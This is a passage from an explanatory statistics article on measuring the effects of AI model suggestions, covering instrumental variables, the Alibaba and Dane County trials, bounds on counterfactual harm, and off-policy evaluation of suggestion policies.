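| Never-takers | 60% | 60% |

Comparing followers with decliners gives only 20 points because the compliers would have done worse with the cache (55%) than the decliners did (60%).

The 25-point estimate applies only to compliers. Never-takers build the cache in both groups, so the experiment provides no evidence of how they would fare with the repaired query, and they may have had good reason to decline it. Always-takers build the cache in neither group, so there is no evidence of how they would fare with it. Imbens and Angrist give the example of the Vietnam War draft lottery. Used as an instrument, the lottery measures the effect of military service on the later earnings of men who would serve if they drew a low number but not if they drew a high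 one. The estimate doesn't cover always-takers, the men who would have volunteered whatever their number.

Evaluators can't identify individual compliers either. Of the 2,500 users who followed the suggestion, about 500 would have repaired the query without it, and evaluators can't tell them from the other 2,000. They can still describe compliers as a group, using a method that Goldsmith-Pinkham (2023) explains in *Canonical Research Designs IV*, a set of lecture slides. Suppose half of the users are junior developers, and the suggestion raises the share who repair the query by 60 percentage points among juniors and 20 among seniors. The average increase is 40 points, so juniors make up 0.50 × 60 / 40, or 75%, of the compliers. An estimated effect of 25 points would then mostly describe juniors.

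### When a declined suggestion still has an effect

The calculation assumes that showing a suggestion affects the result only by changing whether the user follows it. Economists call this the exclusion restriction, and Imbens and Angrist point out that randomization doesn't guarantee it. For example, the draft lottery was random, but Goldsmith-Pinkham notes that being drafted led some men to stay in school or flee to Canada, which could have affected their later lives even though they never served.

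AI suggestions can easily break this assumption. Besides being interrupted, a user who declines the repair may test the cache less carefully, reassured that the assistant examined the code and mentioned only one problem. Another may learn something about the database and build a better cache, or choose a different remedy, such as an index. Bai, Huang and Tabord-Meehan (2024), in *Sharp Testable Implications of Encouragement Designs*, raise a similar possibility with Head Start, an American preschool program. An offer of a place might make a family more aware of the merits of preschool in general and lead it to choose a different preschool.

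Always-takers can be affected too. In *The Economics of Exclusion Restrictions in IV Models*, Jones (2015) gives the example of a randomly assigned college subsidy. Students who would have gone to college anyway end up with more money, which may change how much they work and earn later. Similarly, a user who would have found the repeated query by afternoon may find it in the morning thanks to the assistant and have more time to finish by evening.

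The size of the resulting error is easy to calculate. Let h be the change in never-takers' success, in percentage points, from seeing a suggestion they decline. Since they are half of all users,

0.40 × λ + 0.50 × h = 10, so λ = (10 − 0.50 × h) / 0.40.

| Effect of a declined suggestion on success (h) | Effect of following (λ) |
|---|---|
| −4 points | 30 points |
| −2 points | 27.5 points |
| None | 25 points |
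| +2 points | 22.5 points |
| +20 points | 0 points |

If declined suggestions do slight harm, the standard calculation underestimates the benefit of following the advice, because it counts the harm from distraction as an effect of the advice. The advice would be worthless only if declined suggestions raised success by 20 points, which is hard to believe of a paragraph that the user rejected. In this example, we can therefore be fairly confident that the repair helps compliers, but not of the exact size of the benefit.

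The estimate would be much less reliable if fewer users followed the suggestion. Each point of distraction, h, shifts the estimate, λ, by the ratio of never-takers to compliers, which is 50/40, or 1.25 points. If the suggestion raised following only from 10% to 14%, the ratio would be 86/4, or 21.5, and a distraction of 2 points would shift the estimate by 43 points.

Jones suggests two ways to correct for such effects. One is to take their size from other research. In his example, college appears to raise earnings by 22%, always-takers outnumber compliers two to one, and earlier studies imply that the subsidy lowers always-takers' earnings by about 5%. The corrected estimate is 22 + 2 × 5 = 32%. The other is to measure the effect of the money separately, using a second random draw that gives some students the same amount in cash whether or not they go to college.

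An assistant could use a comparable draw to show some users a notice of the same length with no advice in it. If the notice lowers success by 2 points, the interruption probably hurts followers about as much as decliners. The repair itself would then raise compliers' success by (10 + 2) / 0.40 = 30 points, or 28 after subtracting the 2 points they lose to the interruption. Because the notice contains no advice, this test would not measure any effects the suggestion has by teaching or reassuring users.

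### Doing the opposite, or only half

The estimate also assumes no defiers. A user who was about to repair the query might decide not to because the assistant explained the repair incorrectly, or because they resent being told what to do. Goldsmith-Pinkham lists heavy-handed encouragement as one situation where this assumption can fail. De Chaisemartin (2017) considers defiers a much more serious concern than people who ignore the encouragement, because with defiers the ratio measures a weighted difference between the effects on compliers and on defiers.

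Suppose that 50% of users are compliers, who gain 10 points from repairing the query, and 10% are defiers, who would gain 50. The share of users who repair the query still rises from 10% to 50%. But the gain from the compliers (0.50 × 10 = 5 points) cancels the loss from the defiers (0.10 × 50 = 5 points). The estimated effect is therefore zero, even though repairing the query would benefit everyone whose choice the suggestion changes. In a less extreme case, with 45% compliers and 5% defiers who would gain nothing from the repair, the true effect on compliers would be 10 / 0.45, or about 22 points, instead of the estimated 25.

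Defiers are probably rare when the alternative to a suggestion is silence, but they are more likely when an experiment compares two suggestions. Imbens and Angrist describe two officials who screen applicants for a social program. Even if one official admits more people overall, she may reject some whom the other would admit, because the two officials weigh the criteria differently. Similarly, a detailed version of a suggestion may persuade more users than a short one but lose some who won't read a long message.

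Partial following causes a different problem, because the estimate depends on what counts as following. Suppose the slow report contains three repeated queries. In the shown group, 50% repair all three and another 10% repair only one. In the withheld group, 10% repair all three and none repair only one. If only complete repairs count as following, the estimate remains 25 points, but it includes any effect of the single repairs in the effect of complete repairs. If any repair counts, the difference in following between the groups is 50 points and the estimate falls to 20.

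Evaluators could instead count repaired queries. The average rises from 0.3 to 1.6 per user, so the estimate is 10 / 1.3, or about 7.7 points per repaired query. *Two Stage Least Squares Estimation of Average Causal Effects* extends the method to treatments that vary in intensity, as this one does. The result averages over successive repairs. The first may matter far more than the third, and a single coin toss can't separate their effects. Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Generalized Encouragement-Based Instrumental Variables for Counterfactual Regression* that estimates become noisy when an experiment has far fewer kinds of encouragement than levels of treatment.

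### What the data can reveal

The assumptions can't be proved, but data can sometimes contradict them. If there are no defiers, users who build the cache despite seeing the suggestion would also build it without seeing the suggestion. If the suggestion has no other effect, they would get the same result either way. The share of users who build the cache and fail should therefore be no higher in the shown group than in the withheld group. The same reasoning gives four checks.

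| What the user did, and the result | Shown | Withheld | Should be at least as high in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired the query and succeeded | 40% | 8% | The shown group |
| Repaired the query and failed | 10% | 2% | The shown group |
| Built the cache and succeeded | 30% | 52% | The withheld group |
| Built the cache and failed | 20% | 38% | The withheld group |

The example passes all four checks, but they detect only large violations. A distraction that lowers never-takers' success by 2 points raises the last figure for the shown group by only one point. That figure would exceed 38% only if more than 1,900 of the 2,500 decliners failed, instead of 1,000.

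Bai and colleagues prove that no better test exists for this kind of data, because any results that satisfy the inequalities are compatible with the assumptions. They also derive inequalities for experiments with more than two courses of action, and apply them to a French trial that randomly steered job seekers towards one of three counselling programs: the usual public one, an intensive public one or a private one. The original researchers had treated assignment to the usual program as neutral, but the data contradict this. Some people would join the intensive public program when steered towards the private one, but not when assigned to the usual one, so assignment to the usual program apparently made that program more attractive.

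An assistant's silence may also influence users, since those who take it as approval of their plan may be less likely to try alternatives. When several courses are possible, evaluators should record which one each user took, because they could not see this pattern in a log that contains only "followed" and "declined".

### The Alibaba experiment

Alibaba's trial with new customer service agents estimated both effects on a large scale. At the start of a chat, the assistant's message box displayed a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution. *Generative AI in Action* counts sending this text, with or without edits, as use. It uses the random assignment of access as its instrument. Agents without access couldn't use the assistant, so there were no always-takers or defiers.

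Agents with access used the assistant in an average of 29% of their chats per day, but 18% of them never used it and 6% used it in every chat. The researchers compared agents with and without access on how much their results had changed since the four weeks before the trial. In the main model, access raised use by about 25 percentage points for the speed outcomes and 23 for the ratings, so the effects of use are roughly four times the effects of access.

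| Outcome | Effect of access | Effect of use in every chat instead of none |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | −8.2% | −32.3% |
| Length of the chat | −1.1% | −4.2% |
| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Customers returning with the same problem within three days | No change | No change |

The 32.3% is a difference in logarithms, which corresponds to a reduction of about 28%. The 95% interval for the effect of use on the rate at which customers return runs from about −2 to +2 percentage points, against an average of 38%, so a large improvement is unlikely. Measuring only speed and ratings would not have shown this. The researchers attribute the result to the assistant speeding up diagnosis without changing what Alibaba's rules allowed agents to offer.

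The researchers worried that access might affect agents even when they ignored the suggestions. They argue that the separate box left the normal workflow unchanged, and they found no significant effects among agents who had access but never used it. This is useful evidence, but those agents may have stopped looking at the box, whereas an agent who reads and rejects a suggestion could still lose time. Agents took about 6 to 8 seconds on average to adopt or reject a suggestion, and identifying a problem took about 36 seconds in all. They probably spent some of those 6 to 8 seconds on thinking they would have done anyway. But if rejected suggestions slowed diagnosis by only 2%, the reduction due to use would be about 38% instead of 32%, on the scale of the table.

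The agents also handled two or three chats at once, so using a suggestion in one could free attention for the others or draw it away from them. The estimate attributes any such effect to the chats in which agents used the assistant. Among the fifth of agents with the highest ratings before the trial, access lowered ratings by 0.28 points and raised the share of returning customers by 0.9 points. These agents spent more time away in other chats and replied more slowly in the later stages, after the suggestions had stopped. The researchers suspect that the assistant disrupted an efficient routine, but they consider the evidence for this suggestive.

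Access raised ratings by 0.81 points for the lowest-rated fifth of agents. The average effect of use, +0.18, therefore combines large benefits for some agents with harm to others. This average also gives more weight to the groups whose use rose most. The lowest-rated agents used the assistant in 39% of chats, compared with 18% for the highest-rated.

### Which effect to report

A company deciding whether its assistant should make suggestions needs to know the effect of showing them. This effect accounts for the time lost by users who decline, the users who would have done the same thing anyway, and the good advice that nobody follows. Estimating it doesn't require assuming the exclusion restriction or the absence of defiers, so it should be the main result of any experiment with suggestions. If an assistant acts without asking, compliance is complete, and the effect of showing a suggestion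 is the same as the effect of following it.

The effect of following is for judging the advice itself. The invented figures below compare two suggestions for the slow report.

| Suggestion | Change in following | Effect of following | Effect of showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compress the report's images | 80 points | 5 points | 4 points |
| Redesign the database table | 10 points | 30 points | 3 points |

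If the assistant can show only one of the two suggestions in its present form, it should suggest compressing the images. The other suggestion may have more room for improvement, though, because few people follow it and those who do benefit a great deal. A designer could try explaining it better or drafting the new table in advance.

The designer can't assume that users persuaded by new wording would also gain 30 points. These users would have declined the original version, perhaps because redesigning the table would have broken another part of their program. In the main example, suppose new wording raised the share of users who follow the suggestion from 50% to 70%. Overall success would rise by 5 points if the new followers gained 25 points each, stay the same if they gained nothing, and fall if they had been right to decline. The designer would need to run another experiment with the new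 wording to find out which of these happens.

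## Judging a change of course when the original plan's result is never recorded

Every task in the log of 10,000 moments had a result, because the report was either fast by evening or still slow. Some suggestions leave no such result. Suppose a developer is about to release an update to a program, and the assistant advises dropping it. The developer will soon learn whether the update works, but only if they release it anyway.

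Statisticians say that such data have selective labels, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone records. A fall in failed releases is therefore weak evidence that the advice is good, since an assistant that persuaded developers to cancel every update would also eliminate failures. To judge the advice, evaluators have to count both the plans that went ahead and failed and the abandoned plans that would have succeeded, but the log contains only the first kind.

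### Why the unknown share cancels

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) show in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that randomizing the advice solves part of this problem. An experiment can measure how much the advice changes the number of wrong decisions, but not how many wrong decisions people make with or without it.

A plan is sound if it would succeed, and s is the number of sound plans per 1,000. The other figures below are invented.

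| Per 1,000 plans | Advice withheld | Advice shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went ahead and failed | 160 | 100 | −60 |
| Went ahead and succeeded | 640 | 600 | −40 |
| Abandoned | 200 | 300 | +100 |
| – although sound | s − 640 | s − 600 | +40 |
| Wrong decisions | s − 480 | s − 500 | −20 |

Developers either carry out a sound plan, in which case it succeeds, or abandon it. The number of sound plans they abandon is therefore s minus the number of successes. Nobody knows s, but the developers made their plans before a coin toss decided who would see the advice, so s is the same in both groups apart from chance. It disappears when one group's figure is subtracted from the other's:

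(s − 600) − (s − 640) = 40.

The advice stopped 60 bad plans and 40 good ones, so developers made 20 fewer wrong decisions.

At least 640 plans were sound, because that many succeeded without advice, and at most 840 were, if all 200 abandoned plans were also sound. Developers without advice therefore made between 160 and 360 wrong decisions, and developers with advice made between 140 and 340. These ranges overlap almost completely, but for any given s, developers with advice made 20 fewer wrong decisions.

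The split also shows how well the advice picks out bad plans. Stopping 100 of the 800 plans at random would have ended about 20 bad ones and 80 good ones. The advice did much better, although 40% of the extra abandonments were still mistakes.

The two kinds of mistake rarely cost the same. If pursuing a bad plan costs 1 and abandoning a sound one costs c, the advice changes the total cost per 1,000 plans by

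−60 + 40c,

which is a saving only if c is below 1.5. The advice stops paying if abandoning a good plan costs more than 1.5 times as much as pursuing a bad one. That may well be the case for an update that the developer can reverse in a minute, but not for one that could corrupt customer records.

Evaluators can score each plan 1 if it went ahead and failed, −c if it went ahead and succeeded, and 0 if the developer abandoned it, then compare the two groups' average scores. With c = 1, the averages are −0.48 and −0.50. With 1,000 plans in each group, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 83 fewer wrong decisions per 1,000 to 43 more. Evaluators would need about 20,000 plans per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

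The method requires no assumptions about why developers abandon plans, so it allows for them acting on information that isn't in the log. But it judges only the original plan, not its replacement. If a user drops a sound cache for an even better query repair, the method wrongly counts a mistake. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the right decision may depend on the results of both courses, and that accounting for both generally requires stronger assumptions. The method therefore suits decisions about whether to go ahead or stop. Comparing the success of whole tasks works better for choosing between two ways of doing a job.

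### Warnings that change the plan

The unknown share cancels only if the exclusion restriction holds, meaning that the advice affects the result solely through the decision to go ahead or stop. A developer who reads a warning and releases the update anyway may test it more carefully first. Suppose this extra testing turns 20 failures in the advised group into successes. The table would look the same, but only 580 of the 600 successes would come from plans that were sound to begin with. The number of sound plans abandoned would then have risen by 60 instead of 40. This would offset the 60 fewer failures, leaving no net gain instead of the apparent gain of 20.

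This assumption is more plausible in court, where a judge receives the advice and the arrestee's behaviour determines the result. With an assistant, the same person usually reads the warning and carries out the plan. Evaluators can check whether developers change their updates after a warning by saving each update before the random draw and comparing it with the released version. If many do, the evaluators can run the saved versions on a test copy of the system. Running a sample of abandoned updates there too would supply some of the missing results, although a test copy won't reveal every problem that real customers would encounter.

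### A risk score for judges in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to their own randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, a judge either releases the arrestee on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or demands cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on age and criminal history, rates how likely the arrestee is to miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula turns these ratings into a recommendation. The researchers computed the score and recommendation for every case but gave them to the judge only in randomly chosen cases.

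The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests. The counts come from an earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024).

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge demanded cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |
| Formula recommended cash bail | 344 (36.5%) | 335 (35.3%) |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

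Seeing the score made the judge agree with it somewhat more often but hardly changed how often the judge demanded bail.

In the main results, a release was a mistake if the arrestee went on to commit a new crime, and bail was a mistake if the arrestee would not have committed one on a signature bond. Researchers cannot observe the second kind of mistake even when an arrestee pays the bail and goes free, because they then see how the person behaves on bail, not on a signature bond. Arrestees did not know whether the judge had seen the score, which supports the assumption that the score could affect their behaviour only through the judge's decision.

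The score did not significantly change the overall rate of wrong decisions or the rate of either kind of mistake. A rough calculation from the published rates puts the 95% interval at about 7 percentage points either side of the estimate, so the trial could have missed a modest improvement or harm. A large improvement was unlikely because agreement with the recommendation rose by only 5.6 points. The researchers also looked for cases in which the score would help the judge. Under the best rule they found, the judge would see the score only for some of the highest-risk arrestees, which would reduce wrong decisions by about one percentage point.

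The researchers then asked how well the formula would do if it made the decisions alone, which it never did in the trial. In the group without the score, the judge released 195 people for whom the formula recommended bail, and their later behaviour shows who was right. In another 89 cases, the judge demanded bail although the formula recommended release, so nobody knows how those people would have behaved on a signature bond. The worst case for the formula is that all 89 would have committed a new crime, and the best is that none would have. The group with the score had only 70 such cases. Because random assignment makes the two groups alike, they could use both to narrow the range between the worst and best cases.

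Even with these gaps, the bounds show that following the formula alone would lead to unnecessary bail substantially more often than the judge's decisions did. They show no clear difference in releases followed by a new crime. The judge is therefore the better choice if unnecessary bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as such a release. At lower ratios, the data don't show which is better. The formula was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100. Their summary that the formula performs worse than the judge thus holds for unnecessary bail, but it is not established overall when the two errors are weighted equally. Using Llama 3, an open language model since surpassed by much stronger ones, would also have led to unnecessary bail more often than the judge's decisions did when the researchers gave it the same information.

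All these results come from interim data on about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of the method, not as the trial's final findings.

### How many cases a suggestion rescued or harmed

A user may want to know whether a suggestion saved their own task. Even when every task has a result, an experiment can answer this only within limits. In the log of 10,000 moments, 70% of tasks succeeded with the suggestion shown and 60% with it withheld. Let r be the share of cases that the suggestion would rescue, h the share it would harm, and b the share that would succeed either way. Then

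r + b = 70% and h + b = 60%, so r − h = 10%.

The share of tasks harmed, h, is always 10 percentage points lower than the share rescued, r. Since h can't be negative, r is at least 10%. It is at most 40%, because only the 40% of tasks that fail without the suggestion can be rescued. So h is between 0% and 30%.

| Kind of case | Fewest rescues | Most rescues |
|---|---|---|
| Rescued | 10% | 40% |
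| Harmed | 0% | 30% |
| Successful either way | 60% | 30% |
| Failing either way | 30% | 0% |

Both columns give success rates of exactly 70% and 60%. Dawid and Senn (2023) explain in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* that, in general, the share rescued is at least the average effect (or zero if the effect is negative) and at most the smaller of the success rate with the treatment and the failure rate without it. More cases would reduce the sampling error in the 70% and 60% but would not narrow the range between the two columns. Kallus (2022) proves in *What's the Harm?* that the share harmed can be known exactly only if, for practically every kind of case, the result of one of the two options is certain.

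When a task succeeded after a suggestion, the chance that it would have failed without the suggestion is r divided by 70%. This is called the probability of causation, or the probability of necessity. Since r is between 10% and 40%, the chance is between 14% and 57%, so the data can't show whether the suggestion more likely than not made the difference. When a task failed after a suggestion, the chance that the suggestion caused the failure is h divided by 30%, which could be anything from 0% to 100%.

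### Narrowing the range

Anything that predicts success can tighten these bounds, as long as evaluators record it before the random draw. Suppose half of the tasks involve code the user knows well and half unfamiliar code.

| Tasks | Success, shown | Success, withheld | Rescued | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar code | 55% | 25% | 30–55% | 0–25% |
| Familiar code | 85% | 95% | 0–5% | 10–15% |
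| All, using the split | 70% | 60% | 15–30% | 5–20% |
| All, ignoring the split | 70% | 60% | 10–40% | 0–30% |

The bounds in the third row are averages of those in the first two. The chance that a given success was due to the suggestion now lies between 21% and 43%. The split also proves that the suggestion harms some users, because success on familiar code falls by 10 percentage points when users see the suggestion.

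Kallus found the same pattern in data from the French trial of job counselling, with employment within six months as the outcome. Replacing the private counselling program with the public one would slightly increase employment on average. Judging by the average results alone, this change could have harmed nobody. Once Kallus accounted for job seekers' characteristics, the lower bound on the share harmed was clearly above zero, although the characteristics predicted employment rather poorly and the range of possible shares stayed wide.

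Evaluators can narrow the range further by making assumptions. If they assume that the suggestion never harms anyone, exactly 10% of cases are rescues and the probability of causation is 14%. That is the lowest value in the original range, so assuming the assistant does no harm also gives it the least credit for any particular success. No results could confirm this assumption, though the familiar-code results would refute it.

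A milder assumption is that tasks likely to succeed one way are also more likely to succeed the other way, since some tasks are easier. Without the split, this limits rescues to 28% of cases and harm to 18%, the shares that would occur if the two outcomes were unrelated. The assumption is plausible for many kinds of work, but Sawant and Stensrud (2025) point out in *Counterfactual Harm* that such assumptions are untestable.

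### Whether harm should count separately

A suggestion that raises success by 10 points might have rescued 10% of cases and harmed none, or rescued 40% and harmed 30%. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) argue in *Counterfactual harm* that the difference matters. They imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Survival is 80% with either treatment, but only the second kills patients who would have lived without it, and they make up 10% of all patients. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors prefer the first treatment.

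They define harm by comparison with a default action, which for an assistant would be to leave the user on the original path. An action's harm is the amount by which the user would have been better off under the default, or zero if they would not have been better off. The average effect, r − h, already subtracts harm once. A decision-maker who wants to avoid harm can subtract it again with a weight of λ, so the value of showing the suggestion becomes

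r − h − λh = 10% − λh.

If a harmed case counts twice as much as a rescued one, λ is 1 and the suggestion is worth showing only if it harms fewer than 10% of cases. Both the bounds of 0% to 30% and the narrower bounds of 5% to 20% include values above and below 10%, so neither is enough to decide whether to show it.

In one example, an AI assistant manages an investment for a user called Alice. It can multiply her stake by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 to her return for certain, or cancel the investment. An assistant that maximizes the expected return multiplies the stake by 20, which would turn a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss. An assistant that penalizes variation in the return never makes the safe trade. If the penalty is large enough, it reduces or cancels the investment, because it treats the market's ordinary ups and downs as risks it created. An assistant that penalizes harm compared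 with leaving the investment alone never lowers the expected return, and it makes the safe trade if the penalty is large enough.

Dawid and Senn call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided". They mainly object that choosing the treatment with the higher chance of recovery maximizes the number of recoveries, so any rule that sometimes chooses differently must produce fewer. In *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) draw the same conclusion about deaths, though they say they promote neither approach. Richens and colleagues openly accept this kind of loss, since their harm-averse agent gives up some expected benefit to avoid more harm. The objection therefore shows what is lost by giving harm extra weight, but not that the loss is never worth accepting.

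Sarvet and Stensrud also point out that patients almost never find out whether a treatment harmed them in this sense, so nobody can check from the results whether a policy of avoiding such harm has worked. Two teams of evaluators with identical data could report very different amounts of harm if they made different assumptions. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), the same researchers argue that the two approaches always agree on whether harm is present. If so, the only dispute is over how much weight to give it.

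Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, show how the extra weight can produce an absurd choice. A player must use either a gun that kills with probability 1/6 or one that kills with probability 1/7. If the two outcomes are independent, switching to the safer gun saves the player with probability 6/42 and kills them with probability 5/42. If a death caused by switching counts twice as much as a life saved, the value of switching is

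0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21,

so the player should keep the deadlier gun.

Gelman and Mikhaeil contrast the guns with two antidotes to a snakebite. One fails for the one-sixth of people who have a certain genetic condition, and the other for the one-seventh who have a different condition. The probabilities are the same as for the guns, but switching antidotes sacrifices particular people whom the old one would have saved, and giving their deaths extra weight is easier to defend. For the guns, they propose treating each player's result as random and comparing chances of survival, which favours the safer gun.

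An AI assistant's failures can happen by chance or consistently affect particular users. The assistant might sometimes give bad advice to a user who could have received good advice on another try. But if a suggested repair always breaks on an old version of the database, its failures affect an identifiable group of users. Giving extra weight to harm makes much more sense in the second case, where evaluators can also look for the affected users.

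In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) reply that the roulette rule seems absurd only because of its setting. They apply the same numbers to cash bail, which would prevent a new arrest for about 14% of people and cause one for about 12%. A judge might reasonably give more weight to the harm the state causes, even though bail reduces arrests overall. Koch and colleagues also prove that such preferences are coherent if people hold them about complete sets of potential outcomes, including those that never occur.

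Sawant and Stensrud describe a different problem, which can occur with three or more options. In their invented example about tuberculosis, at least half of patients would do better on strong antibiotics than untreated, and at least half would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two-thirds would do better untreated than on weak antibiotics. Someone who compared two treatments at a time could therefore switch twice, each time to an option that seemed no more harmful than the last, and end up with one that is more harmful than no treatment. Koch and colleagues agree that such pairwise comparisons can be circular, and they offer another way of ranking the options that avoids this. Circularity also can't occur if there are only two possible results, such as success and failure, and harm and benefit have equal weight, because the ranking then follows the success rates.

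For evaluators, the two weights differ most importantly in what an experiment can estimate. The weight c in the software-update example depends only on whether the plan went ahead and whether it was sound, so randomized data are enough to calculate the change in cost. The weight λ depends on both outcomes of the same case, so the data usually give only a range. Evaluators should therefore report both the average effect and the bounds on harm. An evaluator who gives harm extra weight should state how much harm they assume and why. The argument for giving harm extra weight is strongest when the assistant acts without asking, since the user then has no chance to decline.

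Both sides of the dispute can act on evidence that a suggestion does harm on average in a recognizable group of cases. In the example with familiar and unfamiliar code, overall success would rise from 70% to 75% if the assistant made no suggestions about familiar code. The share of cases harmed, which was between 5% and 20%, would fall to at most 12.5%.

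## Testing a new suggestion policy on old logs

A suggestion policy is the rule that determines whether an assistant makes a suggestion and what it suggests. A team may have dozens of ideas for changing the policy, such as having the assistant stay silent about familiar code, and testing each one on users takes weeks. Off-policy evaluation uses data gathered under an old policy to estimate how a new one would perform. It works only where the old policy sometimes did, by chance, what the new one would do, and evaluators have to know how likely that was.

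### What to log

The software should save a record at every moment when the assistant could have spoken, including those when it stayed silent.

| What to save | In the slow-report case |
|---|---|
| Context: everything the policy used to decide | A repeated query, a serious delay, a user in the middle of an edit |
| Candidates, including silence | Repair the query, add an index, say nothing |
| The choice | Repair the query |
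| Propensity: the probability of that choice | 50% |
| Outcome | A fast report with correct figures by evening |

The software has to save the propensity when it makes the choice, because a later version of the assistant may use different probabilities. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) explains that known probabilities are useful because, if the designers set them and the software draws at random, no hidden factor can influence both the choice and the outcome once evaluators account for the logged context.

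The real outcome often arrives weeks later, so a team may log a faster signal, such as a click, but that signal can favor the wrong suggestions. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a simulation of push notifications. The fast signal rose with the real goal across users (a correlation of 0.77), but it ranked the messages in exactly the wrong order. A policy that chose messages by the fast signal did 50% worse on the real goal than random choice. The two rankings were also negatively correlated in the researchers' own marketplace, although with only five messages that could be chance.

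### Reweighting the old cases

Suppose the log contains 1,000 minor problems and 1,000 serious ones. The old policy made suggestions about 20% of the minor problems and 80% of the serious ones, chosen at random within each group. The proposed policy makes suggestions only about serious problems.

| Problem | Old policy's choice | Cases | Successes | Success rate | Weight | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
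| Minor | Spoke | 200 | 136 | 68% | 0 | 0 |
| Minor | Stayed silent | 800 | 576 | 72% | 1.25 | 720 |
| Serious | Spoke | 800 | 560 | 70% | 1.25 | 700 |
| Serious | Stayed silent | 200 | 100 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| All | | 2,000 | 1,372 | 68.6% | | 1,420 |

The new policy would stay silent about all 1,000 minor problems, but the log records the result of silence for only 800, so each of those 800 cases gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25. The 800 serious problems that the old policy spoke about get the same weight. Cases where the new policy would have chosen differently get a weight of zero. The new policy's estimated success rate is 1,420/2,000, or 71%, compared with 68.6% under the old policy.

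This method is inverse propensity weighting. For case i with context xᵢ, choice aᵢ, propensity pᵢ and outcome Yᵢ, the weight and the estimate are

wᵢ = π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / pᵢ and V = (1/n) Σ wᵢYᵢ,

where π(aᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the new policy would make the same choice. The estimate is correct on average if the propensities are right and the old policy had some chance of making every choice the new one would make. Its weakness is noise, because small propensities produce large weights. Here the weights are mild, and the 95% interval for the 2.4-point gain runs from about 0.7 to 4.1 points.

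Pooling all cases would give a success rate of 69.6% when the assistant spoke and 67.6% when it didn't. That 2-point difference hides a 20-point advantage for speaking about serious problems and a 4-point disadvantage for speaking about minor ones.

### Self-normalized and doubly robust estimates

The weights average 1 in the long run, but not in every log. Suppose the old policy happened to speak about 240 minor problems instead of 200, leaving 760 silent cases. At the same success rate, these contribute 684 weighted successes instead of 720, and the estimate drops to 1,384/2,000, or 69.2%, even though no success rate has changed. The self-normalized form divides by the total weight instead of the number of cases:

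V = Σ wᵢYᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

The weights now add up to 1,950, so the estimate is 1,384/1,950, or 71.0%.

Self-normalizing usually reduces noise at the cost of a small bias, which shrinks as the log grows. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that another correction is at least as accurate in large samples. It measures outcomes from a baseline β:

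V = β + (1/n) Σ wᵢ(Yᵢ − β).

With the best β, this method beats self-normalizing unless that β equals the new policy's true success rate. The two are equal in the example because every usable case has the same weight. The advantage can be large when the old and new policies differ a lot. However, evaluators have to estimate the best β, and estimating it from the same log brings back a small bias.

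A different approach is to train a model that predicts the outcome of each choice, and average its predictions for what the new policy would do. This direct method has little noise, but it inherits every mistake in the model. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combine the predictions with weighting:

V = (1/n) Σ [q(xᵢ, π) + wᵢ(Yᵢ − q(xᵢ, aᵢ))].

Here q(xᵢ, aᵢ) is the predicted success rate for the logged choice, and q(xᵢ, π) is the prediction for the new policy's choice. The formula starts from the predictions and uses the logged results to correct them.

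Suppose a poor model predicts 80% success when the assistant stays silent about minor problems and 60% when it speaks about serious ones. The direct method then gives 70%. But the 800 minor cases where the assistant stayed silent produced 64 fewer successes than predicted, and the 800 serious cases where it spoke produced 80 more. Multiplying these differences by the weight of 1.25 gives corrections of −80 and +100. The total rises from 1,400 to 1,420 successes, so the estimate is again 71%.

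The method is called "doubly robust" because it works if either the predictions or the propensities are right. If both are wrong, the estimate's error depends on the product of their errors. Suppose every prediction is 10 points too high and every true propensity is 10% lower than the evaluators assume. At a true success rate of 70%, the direct method is off by 10 points and inverse weighting by 7, but the doubly robust estimate is off by only 1. Accurate predictions also reduce noise, narrowing the interval for the gain in the example to about 1.3 to 3.5 points. Predictions help much less when outcomes are rare and nearly unpredictable, such as clicks on ads.

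Dudík and colleagues checked these properties on nine public classification datasets. They turned each dataset into an artificial log by revealing the result of only one randomly chosen answer per example. Only the direct method was badly biased, and the doubly robust estimates had less error than those from inverse weighting alone.

### Missing cases and hidden reasons

Many assistants have fixed triggers, so their logs contain no variation to learn from. Suppose the old policy had spoken about every minor problem. The new policy would stay silent on those problems, but the log would contain no examples of that. Inverse weighting would count every minor problem as a failure and estimate 700/2,000, or 35%. Self-normalizing would leave out the minor problems and give 700/1,000, or 70%, which is close to the right answer only by luck. The doubly robust estimate would use predictions of what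 happens after silence on minor problems, and no logged result could correct them.

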